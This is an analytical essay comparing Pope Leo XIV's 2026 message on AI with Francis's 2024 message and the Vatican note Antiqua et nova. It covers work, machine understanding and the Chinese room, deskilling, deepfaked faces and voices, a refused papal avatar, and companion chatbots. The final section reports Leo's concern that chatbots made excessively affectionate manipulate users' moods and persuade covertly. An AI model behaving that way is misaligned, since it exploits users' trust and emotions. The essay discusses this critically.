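Later popes gave the Church a reason to prefer preserving jobs. Leo XIII had treated labour chiefly as a means of staying alive, although he thought work would have been a delight if humanity had never sinned. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), an encyclical on work, John Paul II put much more weight on what work does for the worker. *Antiqua et nova* takes the same view, describing work in paragraphs 69 and 70 as a way for people to grow, form relationships and share responsibility for the world. If this view is right, a public income could replace a lost wage but not everything else a person loses with a job.

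Francis had not gone this far in his 2024 message, where he discussed work mostly through questions. The first of his eleven questions about the future was how to protect the professionalism and dignity of people who work in information and communication. Another was how to identify "the paternity of writings", meaning who wrote a text, when anonymity hides its sources. He was concerned there with readers' need to know where information comes from, not with writers' pay. He also feared that unequal access to information could create "new castes" and new forms of exploitation.

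*Antiqua et nova* discusses work much more fully. It grants that AI could raise productivity, create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks. But it says companies often make workers adapt to the pace of machines, when they should design machines to support workers. It also warns that, contrary to the advertised benefits of AI, current uses can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks.

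They also argued that companies might replace people even when society would be worse off because of the technocratic paradigm, Francis's term for letting efficiency, control and profit decide personal and social questions. In a society that judges everything by efficiency, they argued, human beings eventually become a cost to cut. They held that a person's life has value whatever that person produces. They concluded that AI should assist human judgment, not replace it, and asked the international community to give high priority to job security and just wages.

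The table sorts the main claims about work by how they appear in the 2026 message.

| Claim | Earlier text | 2026 message |
|---|---|---|
| Society should protect the dignity of information workers | A question in Francis's 2024 message | Sharpened into a demand to protect their authorship and ownership |
| AI should not degrade creativity | A general rule in *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 70 | Sharpened into a warning that AI could dismantle much of the creative industry |
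| Companies are using great works of art merely to train machines | None | New |
| AI can deskill workers and put them under surveillance | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 67 | Absent |
| Just wages and secure jobs should be a high priority | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 70 | Absent |

The complaint about training is new. The departments had noted that developers train AI on material made by people, but they did not present this as wrong. Leo XIV objects that developers are reducing masterpieces to raw material, and later in the message asks for protection of the "authorship and sovereign ownership" of work by journalists and other creators. He does not say whether companies should pay for the works they use or whether creators should be able to refuse.

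An argument in *Rerum novarum* would have helped Leo XIV here. When Leo XIII defended the farmer's right to his field, he asked whether it was just for someone else to enjoy the fruit of the farmer's labour. A novelist could ask the same about a company that trains a model on her books and sells the results, since she leaves the impress of her personality on a novel at least as clearly as a farmer does on a field. The cases differ because the novelist still has her book after a company copies it, while a farmer who loses his field has nothing left to farm. Her loss depends on whether readers then buy machine-made books instead of hers, which is close to the danger Leo XIV describes.

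Leo XIV also defends creative work because he fears that people will become "passive consumers" of products with no author, and that they will fail to grow if they give up their creativity. He had used nearly the same expression in December 2025. Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* quotes him telling a conference that human beings are called to be "co-workers in the work of creation". He is therefore defending everyone's need to make things, as well as the livelihood of professionals. This is closer to the reasoning in *Antiqua et nova*, where work forms the worker, than to Leo XIII's argument about wages.

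Because the message is for people in the media, it could reasonably say more about journalists and artists than about warehouse staff. But many people in the media also worry about layoffs and falling pay, and Leo XIV could have mentioned these worries in a sentence. He discusses what they make and who owns it, but not their working conditions.

He returned to the wider subject in the encyclical, which has a chapter on work. When he presented it in May, he said he had heard troubling accounts of algorithms that can block access to employment, healthcare and security because of biased data. He also said that nobody may be reduced to productivity. *Antiqua et nova* had stated the same principle when it rejected measuring human lives by economic output.

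On 5 October, Leo told the Vatican's labour associations that AI cannot replace human work, according to EWTN News' *Pope Leo XIV to Vatican employees* (2026). Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk* (2026) reports that he gave that warning in Argentina in November, speaking of both AI and automation, and urged governments to use access to work as a measure of economic progress. On the same visit, he met popular movements, which are organizations of poor and informal workers, and spoke to them about land, housing and work, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Papa Leone* (2026). Francis had used those three words with the same movements since 2014.

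A government that followed this advice could not call an economy successful just because output and welfare payments were rising while fewer people had jobs. Leo XIV thus sided with *Antiqua et nova* on a choice that *Rerum novarum* had left open, more directly than in anything he wrote about work in January.

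## Human intelligence and machine intelligence

Before Leo XIV became pope, Francis and the two Vatican departments behind *Antiqua et nova* taught that machines imitate the results of intelligence without having the human kind. Leo repeated the claim more briefly in January 2026. If AI comes to do most paid work as well as people do, many will conclude that it is as intelligent as people are, an inference this teaching rejects. A new system can disprove versions of the claim about what a machine can do, but better performance does not obviously affect versions about what a machine is. The Vatican did not always distinguish between the two.

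### Francis on wisdom and decisions

In his 2024 message, Francis called "machine learning" the more correct term and warned that the word "intelligence" can mislead. He granted that machines store and correlate data far better than people do, but wrote that "human beings alone are capable of making sense of that data". Making sense of a blood test could mean working out which disease would explain the numbers, which a machine may do better than a doctor. It could also mean realizing, as a doctor does, what the diagnosis will mean for a patient with small children.

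Francis did not specify which he meant, but his account of wisdom of the heart suggests the second. He defined this wisdom as the virtue that lets people integrate the whole and its parts, their decisions and the consequences, and "our past and our future". It involves knowledge as well as character, because someone can know all the facts about a situation and still not see what matters in it. The past and future he lists are the knower's own, so more data would not supply what is missing. He also called this wisdom a gift of the Holy Spirit and concluded that people cannot get it from machines. Readers who do not believe in the Holy Spirit can still accept that knowing the facts of a life is different from living it.

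The phrase "wisdom of the heart" does not appear in the 2026 message. Leo lists "wisdom and knowledge" among the things that AI simulates, so he keeps Francis's conclusion but omits Francis's explanation of what wisdom is.

Francis (2024) distinguished choosing from deciding in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his June 2024 address to the G7 leaders. A machine chooses when it picks one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can do this too, but they can also decide, which requires a practical evaluation of what is at stake. He connected deciding with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

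Pope Francis gave the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using data such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin and credit rating. Francis objected that people are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. The objection is not very strong, since a program could include the chance of change in its estimate, and a tired judge might forget to consider it.

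The distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision is more convincing as a point about responsibility. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* quotes it in paragraph 46 and adds that people who follow an AI's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. Even if machines cannot decide, a rule against letting them do so has a purpose, because a machine's choice can take the place of a human decision. For example, if a judge signs whatever a program recommends, a prisoner can be kept in jail without anyone having decided that he should be.

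Leo does not distinguish choosing from deciding in the 2026 message, although he does insist that nobody can escape personal responsibility for the future.

### The argument of *Antiqua et nova*

In paragraphs 10 to 35, the departments developed Francis's brief remarks into an argument with six steps:

1. AI researchers take a functional view of intelligence. They judge a system by whether it produces the right responses, however it produces them.
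2. Human intelligence belongs to a whole person. It includes grasping truth as well as reasoning, and people exercise it through their bodies, their relationships and their desire for truth.
3. AI has no body and no life history. It computes from data, some of which records other people's experiences.
4. AI can therefore imitate some results of human intelligence, but it does not have the same faculty.
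5. People who treat the two as equivalent risk valuing human beings by the work they can do.
6. People should therefore regard AI as a product of human intelligence and not as an artificial form of it.

For step 1, the departments cited the computer scientist John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field. He defined the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. The departments also cited Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. They objected that "behaviour" here covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out most of human experience, including emotion and moral and religious sensibility. Many engineers would agree, because they use the definition as a research goal and not as a theory of the mind.

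*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, draws on Thomas Aquinas, who described two ways in which a single intelligence works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. *Intellectus* is the inward grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and gives it a starting point. A pupil uses *ratio* when she follows a geometrical proof line by line, and *intellectus* when she sees that the result has to be true.

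The departments also included the body in their account of human intelligence. They held that spirit and matter form a single human nature, so the body is not a container for the soul. They wrote that people learn with and through one another, and want to know why things are the way they are even when the answer is of no use to them. Their examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. They wrote that people can gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match this.

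The move from step 3 to step 4 is the hardest to defend. A woman who learned French from a grammar book and a man who learned it from his mother both know French, so a difference in how two minds acquired an ability does not prove that one of them lacks it. AI's lack of a body cannot settle the matter for Catholics either, because they believe that God and the angels are intelligent without having bodies. The departments can answer that they were describing human intelligence, which does need a body, but that shows only that AI is not intelligent in the human way. In paragraph 12 they also deny that AI has "the ability to think" at all. To support that claim they need their Christian account of the person, because facts about computers are not enough.

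The Vatican departments base human dignity on people being made in the image of God, so a machine that matched every human ability would not make an unconscious patient worth any less.

### "Syntax and semantics" and the Chinese room

In the 2026 message, Leo XIV warns that uncritical reliance on AI can erode people's ability to "distinguish between syntax and semantics". Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics is what the expression means. "The square root of Tuesday is jealous" has good syntax but makes no sense. Leo implies that a fluent text can lack something its readers ought to notice, and in the same part of the message he calls AI's products "unthought thoughts". His warning is about users, though, and he does not say in this passage that machines have syntax without semantics.

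The nearest earlier parallel is in note 40 of *Antiqua et nova*, which states that people can understand a message in a way that goes beyond its material structure, such as computer code, and that this ability needs a personal subject to be fully realized. Leo turns this description of human understanding into a warning that people can lose some of it.

Philosophers will connect the phrase with John Searle, an American philosopher who used the same two words to argue against claims that computers could think. Leo does not mention Searle, and the phrase is not evidence that he drew on Searle's work, because the terms are also common in linguistics and logic and Leo has a degree in mathematics. The comparison is still useful because Searle gave an argument for a conclusion that the Vatican's authors reached mostly from theology.

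*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to software by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A reader can tell without being told that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions. Some researchers inferred that such a program literally understood the story, a position Searle named "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

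Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. Without his knowing it, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he passes out of the room are answers. He comes to follow the rules so well that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so the program cannot be enough to make it understand. He concluded that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics".

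Defenders of strong AI answered that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responded to this "systems reply" that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man in the Chinese room to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. He wrote that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a later version by the philosopher David Cole. If people asked the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast or express his beliefs or memories. Any mind that understood the questions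 would therefore be someone other than Searle. Cole's argument shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese cannot rule out such a mind, though it does not prove that one exists.

Supporters of the "robot reply" concede more to Searle. They agree that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but think it could learn if it had a camera, arms and a body to move around in. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know where they came from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of link between words and the world, and that other links might work. *Antiqua et nova* also connects understanding with bodily experience, but the departments had in mind a life in which one can fall ill and be forgiven, which a camera does not provide.

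Searle's view only partly supports the Vatican's. He thought that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. He denied only that running a program could be enough for thought. In note 10, the departments considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. They wrote that even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature".

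### What AI had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

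At least one papal statement is out of date. Francis told the G7 leaders that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts, but repeats those that it finds". Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to find and repeat. Human mathematicians also build on existing mathematics, as Claude may have done. *Antiqua et Nova*, published seven months after Francis's speech, is more careful, and grants in paragraphs 3 and 8 that AI can produce solutions its programmers had not foreseen.

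Leo's remark about probability is more defensible. He wrote that systems which present statistical probability as knowledge offer, at best, "approximations of the truth". A language model does generate text by estimating what is likely to come next, but a proof that has passed the Lean checkers is not an approximation, because the checking supplied grounds that a likely answer lacks. Similarly, a woman with one lottery ticket in a million will probably lose, but she does not know that she has lost until she hears the result. Leo also asked users to seek external validation of the sources that AI gives them, and the Lean checkers did something similar for the proof. His criticism applies much better to an unchecked answer from a chatbot.

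The proof is also an unusual example of *ratio* without *intellectus*. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reported that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. The Lean checker works much as Searle did in his room, testing each line by its form without understanding what a prime number is.

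But this does not show that Claude had no grasp of the argument. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one means choosing a promising route from far more possibilities than anyone could try. People would credit a mathematician with insight if she had made Claude's late suggestion.

The table separates the Vatican's statements about performance from those about what a machine is.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Position in December 2026 |
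|---|---|---|
| Generative AI does not develop new analyses or concepts (Francis, G7 address) | Performance | Overtaken |
| AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (Vatican, *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 32) | Performance, as "currently" suggests | Open, and dependent on whether giving good moral advice counts as discernment |
| Only human beings can make sense of data (Francis, 2024 message) | Could be either | Overtaken if it means finding explanations, but not if it means seeing why they matter in a person's life |
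| Machines choose but do not decide (Francis, G7 address) | What a machine is | Unaffected by better choices |
| Even AGI would remain functional (Vatican, *Antiqua et nova*, note 10) | What a machine is | No performance could overturn it |

### Can any evidence count against the Vatican's view?

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its role in a system, not by what the system is made of, will object to the last row. On their view, to understand arithmetic is to be able to calculate, explain the method, notice mistakes and handle new problems. If a machine can do all of this, anyone who denies that it understands should be able to say what is missing and how we could detect it. People, too, have only words and behaviour by which to judge whether others understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument from evolution: natural selection could not have favoured a hidden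 ingredient that made no difference to how our ancestors behaved.

Functionalists can also ask us to imagine a man whose neurons fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial one that responds to its neighbours in exactly the same way, and he carries on talking as before. If he has stopped understanding by the end, it is hard to say which operation was responsible. Recent systems have encouraged the critics, and Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models have fatally undermined the Chinese room. A functionalist would object that, under note 10, no possible evidence could count against the Vatican's conclusion, and would see this as a reason to distrust it.

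A Catholic can answer that functionalism is also a philosophical premise, and that no test result could prove it. A perfect computer model of digestion does not digest anything, so a perfect model of understanding might not understand anything. The functionalist will reply that a computer model of addition really does add. They disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or addition, which the Riemann proof cannot settle.

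The Catholic case is more persuasive about human beings. A newborn baby can perform hardly any intellectual tasks and an unconscious patient can perform none, so a purely functional measure of intelligence would rank both below a chatbot. *Antiqua et Nova* treats intelligence as part of human nature, which the baby and the patient have whether or not they can use it. A functionalist could accept the ranking and still say that the baby matters far more than the chatbot, because moral worth need not depend on intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* also bases worth on something other than ability, so its defense of the baby's worth does not depend on its view of machine intelligence.

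If no success could show that a machine understands, then its performance is not evidence either way. Catholics who rely on note 10 should therefore not also cite a chatbot's silly mistakes as proof that it cannot think.

### Whether relying on AI weakens thinking

Leo largely avoids this dispute in his message. He writes that the central question is what people can achieve by growing in humanity and knowledge, not what machines can or will be able to do. His warning about mental laziness would hold even if Claude understood mathematics perfectly, because a student who lets it do her homework learns no more than if a brilliant older brother had done it.

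*Antiqua et nova* had given a narrower version of the warning, about schools. It said that extensive use of AI could erode students' ability to perform some skills on their own (paragraph 81), and it distinguished systems designed to develop critical thinking from the many others that merely provide answers (paragraph 82). Leo applied the warning to everyone and added emotional and communication skills to what people might lose. He also put more blame on the user, who is "choosing to evade the effort of thinking". But he did not distinguish between systems that prompt people to think and systems that think for them.

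An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey suggests that this distinction matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 as well, or with a tutor version of the chatbot that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a subsequent exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

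The students had only a few sessions with the software, so the experiment shows that they failed to learn something new, which is not quite the loss Leo predicts. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

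The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Still, one would expect a fall like this if Leo were right about professional skills. Neither study tests his claim about emotional and communication skills, or follows people long enough to support his phrase "in the long run".

Studies like these also cannot show which skills are worth keeping. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division, and a hospital that always had AI available might accept that its doctors were worse without it. Leo is concerned because he believes people grow in relation to God and others by using the abilities they were given. This is a good reason to protect imagination and reading comprehension, but he does not explain how to tell such abilities from those people can safely leave to machines.

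## The heart, the face and the voice

Leo's worry about what people lose when machines think for them depends on a belief he shared with Francis and the two Vatican departments that God made human beings for a relationship with himself and with one another. In explaining this belief, Francis began with the heart in 2024, the departments gave more attention to the body and to other people in 2025, and Leo began with the face and the voice in 2026.

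### From the heart to the face

Francis wrote that reflection on AI "must begin with the human heart". In the Bible, he explained, the heart is where people feel, desire and make free decisions, and above all where they meet God. He had used the image in two earlier communications messages, on hearing in 2022 and on speaking in 2023. It suited his view of technology, because he thought "the inclination of the heart" turns everything within people's reach into either an opportunity or a threat.

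In that message, Francis called people creatures and warned them against the temptation to become "like God without God", an allusion to the story of Adam and Eve. He did not use the phrase "image of God".

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* mentions the image of God in its first paragraph, and note 9 adds that the body shares in this image. The note makes this point against transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits and who, in the Vatican's view, treat the body as an obstacle. Paragraphs 18 to 20 trace the human need for relationships to God, whom Christians believe to be three persons who give themselves to one another in love.

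*Antiqua et nova* returns to the heart in paragraph 107, just after its warning against worshipping machines. It quotes the Second Vatican Council on people who enter their own heart, where God waits for them and where they decide their destiny. It also quotes several lines from *Dilexit nos*, an encyclical on the heart of Jesus that Francis had published three months earlier. In one, Francis writes that the Lord offers to treat each person as a "Thou", meaning someone to speak with.

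Leo XIV expresses a very similar thought near the start of his message, writing that God wanted man and woman to be "his interlocutors", or partners in conversation. But he calls faces and voices "the defining elements of every encounter with others" and never mentions the heart as the centre of a person. People encounter someone's face and voice first and cannot see into their heart.

Leo's message therefore repeats the belief from *Antiqua et nova* that God made people in his image, but it newly starts from the face and voice and leaves out the heart. Francis had already written in 2024 that living relationships require "sensitivity to faces and facial expressions", and *Antiqua et nova* quotes in note 123 his 2013 advice to risk meeting others face to face.

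Leo XIV later joined the two images in an address on 22 May 2026 to a conference named after his message. He said that the human heart cannot understand its own worth apart from the heart of Christ. Truly preserving anyone's face and voice must therefore, he said, involve an encounter with Christ, whom he called "the image of the invisible God", a phrase from the New Testament. He had evidently not given up the older image of the heart when he left it out in January.

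### What the new image adds

Software can copy a face from photographs and a voice from a short recording, though nobody can record a heart in the biblical sense. Anyone who has a copied face or voice can store it, sell it or make it say things the person never said. When Leo XIV warns that AI can end up "usurping our faces and voices", he connects a belief about the person with a harm that victims can identify and lawmakers can define much more easily than the loss of the wisdom of the heart.

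Francis had already raised this harm when he mentioned audio messages that use someone's voice to say things that person never said. He added that he had been the subject of faked images himself. In paragraph 90, the departments had written more generally that the data people generate expresses their relationships and can give others power over them. Leo strengthened both points by treating the face and voice as sacred, so that copying them without consent does more than break a privacy rule.

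The image of the face and voice covers fewer harms than that of the heart. A man who lets a chatbot make all his decisions still has his own face and voice, and nobody has copied them. To include such cases, Leo also uses the words figuratively. He writes that surrendering our imagination to machines would mean "hiding our faces and silencing our voices". This extends the warning to more people but no longer ties it to a specific technical harm.

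Leo objects to fakes made without the victim's consent, but he does not say whether an actor may sell the right to copy her face or voice. Sacred things are not usually for sale, but actors have always earned their living with their faces and voices.

### Gregory of Nyssa on the face

The passage Leo cites comes from *On the Making of Man*, a treatise that Gregory of Nyssa wrote around 379 as an Easter gift for his brother Peter. Gregory compares God to a painter. A painter uses colours to copy a person's looks onto a picture, but God has no shape or colour to copy, so he paints his likeness in human beings with virtues. Gregory lists purity, freedom from passion and "alienation from all evil" among these virtues. He adds that God is mind, word and love, and that people resemble God in these as well.

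In the English version of Leo's footnote, Gregory says that God made love "our feature too", which is also the wording of the older English translation. Elpenor's *That Man is a Likeness of the Divine Sovereignty* prints the Greek beside the English, and the Greek word here is *prósōpon*, the word for "face" with which Leo begins his message. More literally, Gregory wrote that God made love our face. This link to Leo's opening is the best reason for choosing the passage, but it is lost in the English footnote.

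This differs slightly from Leo's claim that God imprinted a reflection of his love on our faces. Leo means physical faces, while for Gregory the face is love itself. The quotation in Leo's footnote also ends with a clause about people recognizing their dignity through love, but Gregory has nothing like it at that point. He then quotes Jesus telling his disciples that people will know them by their love, and warns that without love "the whole stamp of the likeness is transformed".

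That warning is hard to reconcile with Leo's description of the reflection as "indelible". One possible reading is that God's mark on a cruel man remains, but the man no longer looks much like God. Leo does not discuss the difficulty, and the footnote does not mention it.

### Where the word "person" comes from

Leo's derivation of the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, from *personare*, "to sound through", is ancient. In Rolfe's translation of the *Noctes Atticae* (1927), the Roman writer Aulus Gellius praises a scholar named Gavius Bassus for this derivation. Bassus reasoned that a mask covers the whole head and leaves the voice only one way out, which makes the voice clearer and more resonant.

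Modern scholars mostly doubt that *persona* comes from *personare*. The linguist Anthony Grant, in his entry *person* for the World Loanword Database, calls the link a folk etymology, an explanation people invent because two words sound alike. He thinks *persona* may have come from *phersu*, a word in Etruscan, the language of Rome's northern neighbours. Etymonline's *Origin and history of person* quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* of 1989 on the main objection, that "the long o makes a difficulty". The *o* is long in *persona* but short in *personare*, and Latin speakers would not normally have lengthened it when they made a noun from the verb. The Etruscan theory is not certain either, and Wiktionary lists the origin as unknown.

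Some scholars have in turn linked *phersu* with the Greek *prósōpon*, which could mean a mask as well as a face. If they are right, Leo's two words share an origin, and neither *prósōpon* nor the Latin *persona* derives from a word for sound.

A critic could say that the history of the word *persona* counts against Leo. According to Etymonline, it first meant "a mask, a false face", which describes a chatbot's invented character better than a human being whom God has called by name.

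The argument still holds, because a word's origin does not determine its current meaning, much less the nature of the thing it names. "Muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse". eCampusOntario's *Form and Meaning*, a university textbook, uses *persona* as an example of how much a word's meaning can change. The word once meant a mask, and Christian writers helped change its meaning by using it for the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, whom they did not regard as masks.

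Leo's reasons for calling faces and voices sacred come from the Bible and do not depend on either etymology. Without the etymologies, he would lose an attractive opening and, for readers who do not share his faith, some of the appearance that the ancient world agreed with him. The slip is a little awkward because his message asks people to check their sources.

### People who cannot speak

Leo's image has a more serious problem. If God's love shows in the face and the voice, a reader might conclude that it shows less in people who have never spoken, or in people whose faces have changed so much from burns or disease that old friends do not recognize them.

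Gregory of Nyssa thinks the likeness to God has nothing to do with shape or colour, so in his view no injury to the face can damage it. But his account is less helpful for a newborn baby or a woman in a coma, who cannot practise the virtues he lists.

The better answer is the principle in paragraph 34 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* that dignity does not depend on abilities, which include speech. Leo's order of ideas fits this principle, because he writes first that God created people in his image and then that God gave them faces and voices. On that account, someone who loses one of these gifts is still the person God gave it to.

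The departments also wrote in paragraph 61 that true empathy includes grasping the meaning behind another person's silences. So people can still have an encounter with someone who cannot speak, although the listener has to make more effort.

Leo could have said this but did not, so his readers need the older text to avoid inferring that dignity depends on the ability to speak. Francis's image of the heart needs the same correction. The heart is more inclusive than the voice, since people who cannot speak have one too, but if it is where people make decisions, the woman in the coma is not using hers. Any picture of the person will favour some ability, so the departments were wise to base dignity on something other than ability.

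### A restored voice and an artificial pope

Suppose a teacher learns she has motor neurone disease and will lose her speech. While she still can, she records herself reading aloud, and a company uses the recordings to build a synthetic version of her voice. A year later she types with her eyes, and her children hear the words in the voice they know.

Leo XIV's reasons for objecting to AI "simulating human voices and faces" do not apply to the teacher's software, though the phrase seems to condemn it when read alone. She agreed to have her voice copied, she chooses the words, and her children know that software produces the speech. Without it they would have less of a relationship with her, and it would be strange to cite a message about preserving voices as a reason to stop her using it.

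The earlier texts support this reading. Francis granted that simulation "can be useful in certain specific fields" and called it perverse only when it distorts our relationships with others and with reality. In paragraph 63, the departments approved of AI that helps people form genuine connections with one another.

In a later chapter of his treatise, Gregory of Nyssa compares the mind to a skilled musician who has lost his voice and makes his art known with a flute or a lyre. The mind has no body of its own, he explains, and uses the body to express itself. The departments would not have accepted this as a full account of a human being, because they denied that the body is only an outer shell, but they could agree that the music is still the musician's.

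The case is harder if the software finishes the teacher's sentences. She might welcome this, since typing with her eyes is slow, and she still chooses whether to accept each suggestion she reads. But if the program answered her children while she slept, they would hear her voice saying things she had neither written nor approved.

The second case is real. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) reports that someone asked Leo to authorize "an artificial me". Anyone could have logged on to a website for a personal audience with the artificial pope and got answers to their questions. Leo told the journalist Elise Allen that he had refused, and said that if anybody should not have an avatar, "the pope is high on the list". Allen interviewed him on 30 July 2025 for a biography published that September. The heise online article *Leo XIV does not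 want to become an AI pope* also reports the refusal.

Leo told Allen that projects like the avatar create "a fake world" in which people begin to wonder what is true. He said that life has meaning because of human beings and their encounters with one another, in which they also discover God. The day before the interview, a band performed in front of a giant picture of him at a Church festival in Rome, as a photograph with the Catholic News Service article shows, so he cannot have been objecting to copies of his face as such. People could ask the avatar for advice, which they cannot do with a picture.

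The message, written about six months later, does not mention the avatar, but its reasoning implies that the avatar would have been wrong. The main problem is that the site would have offered visitors a meeting with Leo in which he took no part. He would not have heard their questions, chosen the answers or known that the visitors existed. The people behind the idea asked for Leo's permission, but his consent would not have solved this problem, and neither would a clear label to stop visitors mistaking the avatar for him.

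His office makes this worse because Catholics give weight to what a pope teaches. A woman who asked the avatar whether she could leave a violent husband might take the reply as his guidance. It is hard to say who would be responsible for that reply, since Leo would not have written it and the departments had ruled out blaming a machine.

Very few Catholics will ever have a private audience with the pope. A defender of the avatar could argue that most of them must therefore choose between an artificial pope and no pope at all, and that a lonely believer in a remote village might benefit from the artificial one. This is a fair argument for making papal teaching easier to find, which a search tool could do by quoting Leo's texts and citing the source of each line. It is a weaker argument for giving the tool his face, which adds no information and suggests personal attention that the visitor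 would not be getting.

By the same reasoning, Leo could let software read one of his speeches in Korean with a copy of his voice. If he had approved the translation and listeners knew about the software, his position would be close to the teacher's, because the words would be his and he could answer for them.

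## Simulated friendship and affectionate chatbots

The artificial pope that Leo refused to authorize would have used a real man's identity. Most chatbots that people treat as friends don't copy any particular person's face or voice, but Leo objects to them because they imitate friendship itself. Vatican authors had already raised this objection, but they wrote much less about how the imitation affects people who enjoy it.

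### From a general caution to the "affectionate" chatbot

Francis did not discuss chatbots as companions in 2024. His closest remark was that simulation can become perverse, but he was writing about deepfakes. He also warned against "echo chambers", where people hear only opinions like their own. A reader could apply either remark to a companion app.

A year later, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* discussed the subject directly in paragraphs 58 to 63. It observed that some people had turned to AI for companionship or even emotional bonds, but said that AI can only simulate relationships. It argued that emotions are more than facial expressions or suitable phrases because they reflect how a whole person, body included, relates to the world. It added that empathy requires welcoming another person's "otherness" without confusing that person's experience with one's own. It called AI "a tool, not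 a person" and condemned using it to deceive people in relationships, including sexual ones.

To anthropomorphize a machine is to treat or present it as if it were a person. The Vatican departments blamed the language that AI practitioners use for encouraging this. Leo XIV blames the systems' conversational and adaptive structure, which lets them imitate feelings. His criticism is more demanding, because a company could remove every misleading word from its advertising and still sell a chatbot that tells users it has missed them.

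Leo also adds that such a chatbot gains influence by being affectionate, always being available and adapting to each user. The departments had worried that people would settle for an imitation of friendship, but had not suggested that the imitation might control users' moods.

The English version sounds harsher here because it says "chatbots are excessively 'affectionate'", as if all of them were. The Italian original, the Vatican's *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), criticizes chatbots *resi eccessivamente "affettuosi"*, which means "made excessively affectionate", and the French version has the same verb. Leo's complaint is therefore partly about the choices developers make.

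The English also loses a link to the earlier teaching. It says there can be no friendship "without embracing others", but the Italian speaks of welcoming *alterità*, or otherness. The Italian wording is very close to what the departments had written about empathy.

The table compares Leo's main claims about simulated friendship with the nearest earlier statements.

| Claim in the 2026 message | Nearest earlier statement | Label |
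|---|---|---|
| AI imitates feelings and simulates relationships | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraphs 61 and 63 | Repeated |
| People who replace others with AI lose real encounters | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraphs 58 and 63 | Repeated |
| Friendship requires us to accept that others are different | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 61, on empathy | Sharpened |
| Humanlike behaviour is deceptive even when it is entertaining | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraphs 59 and 62, on describing or presenting AI as a person | Sharpened |
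| Chatbots are surprisingly good at covert persuasion | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 53, on companies that might use AI to manipulate opinion | Sharpened |
| AI can surround people with mirrors of themselves | Francis's 2024 remark on echo chambers | Sharpened |
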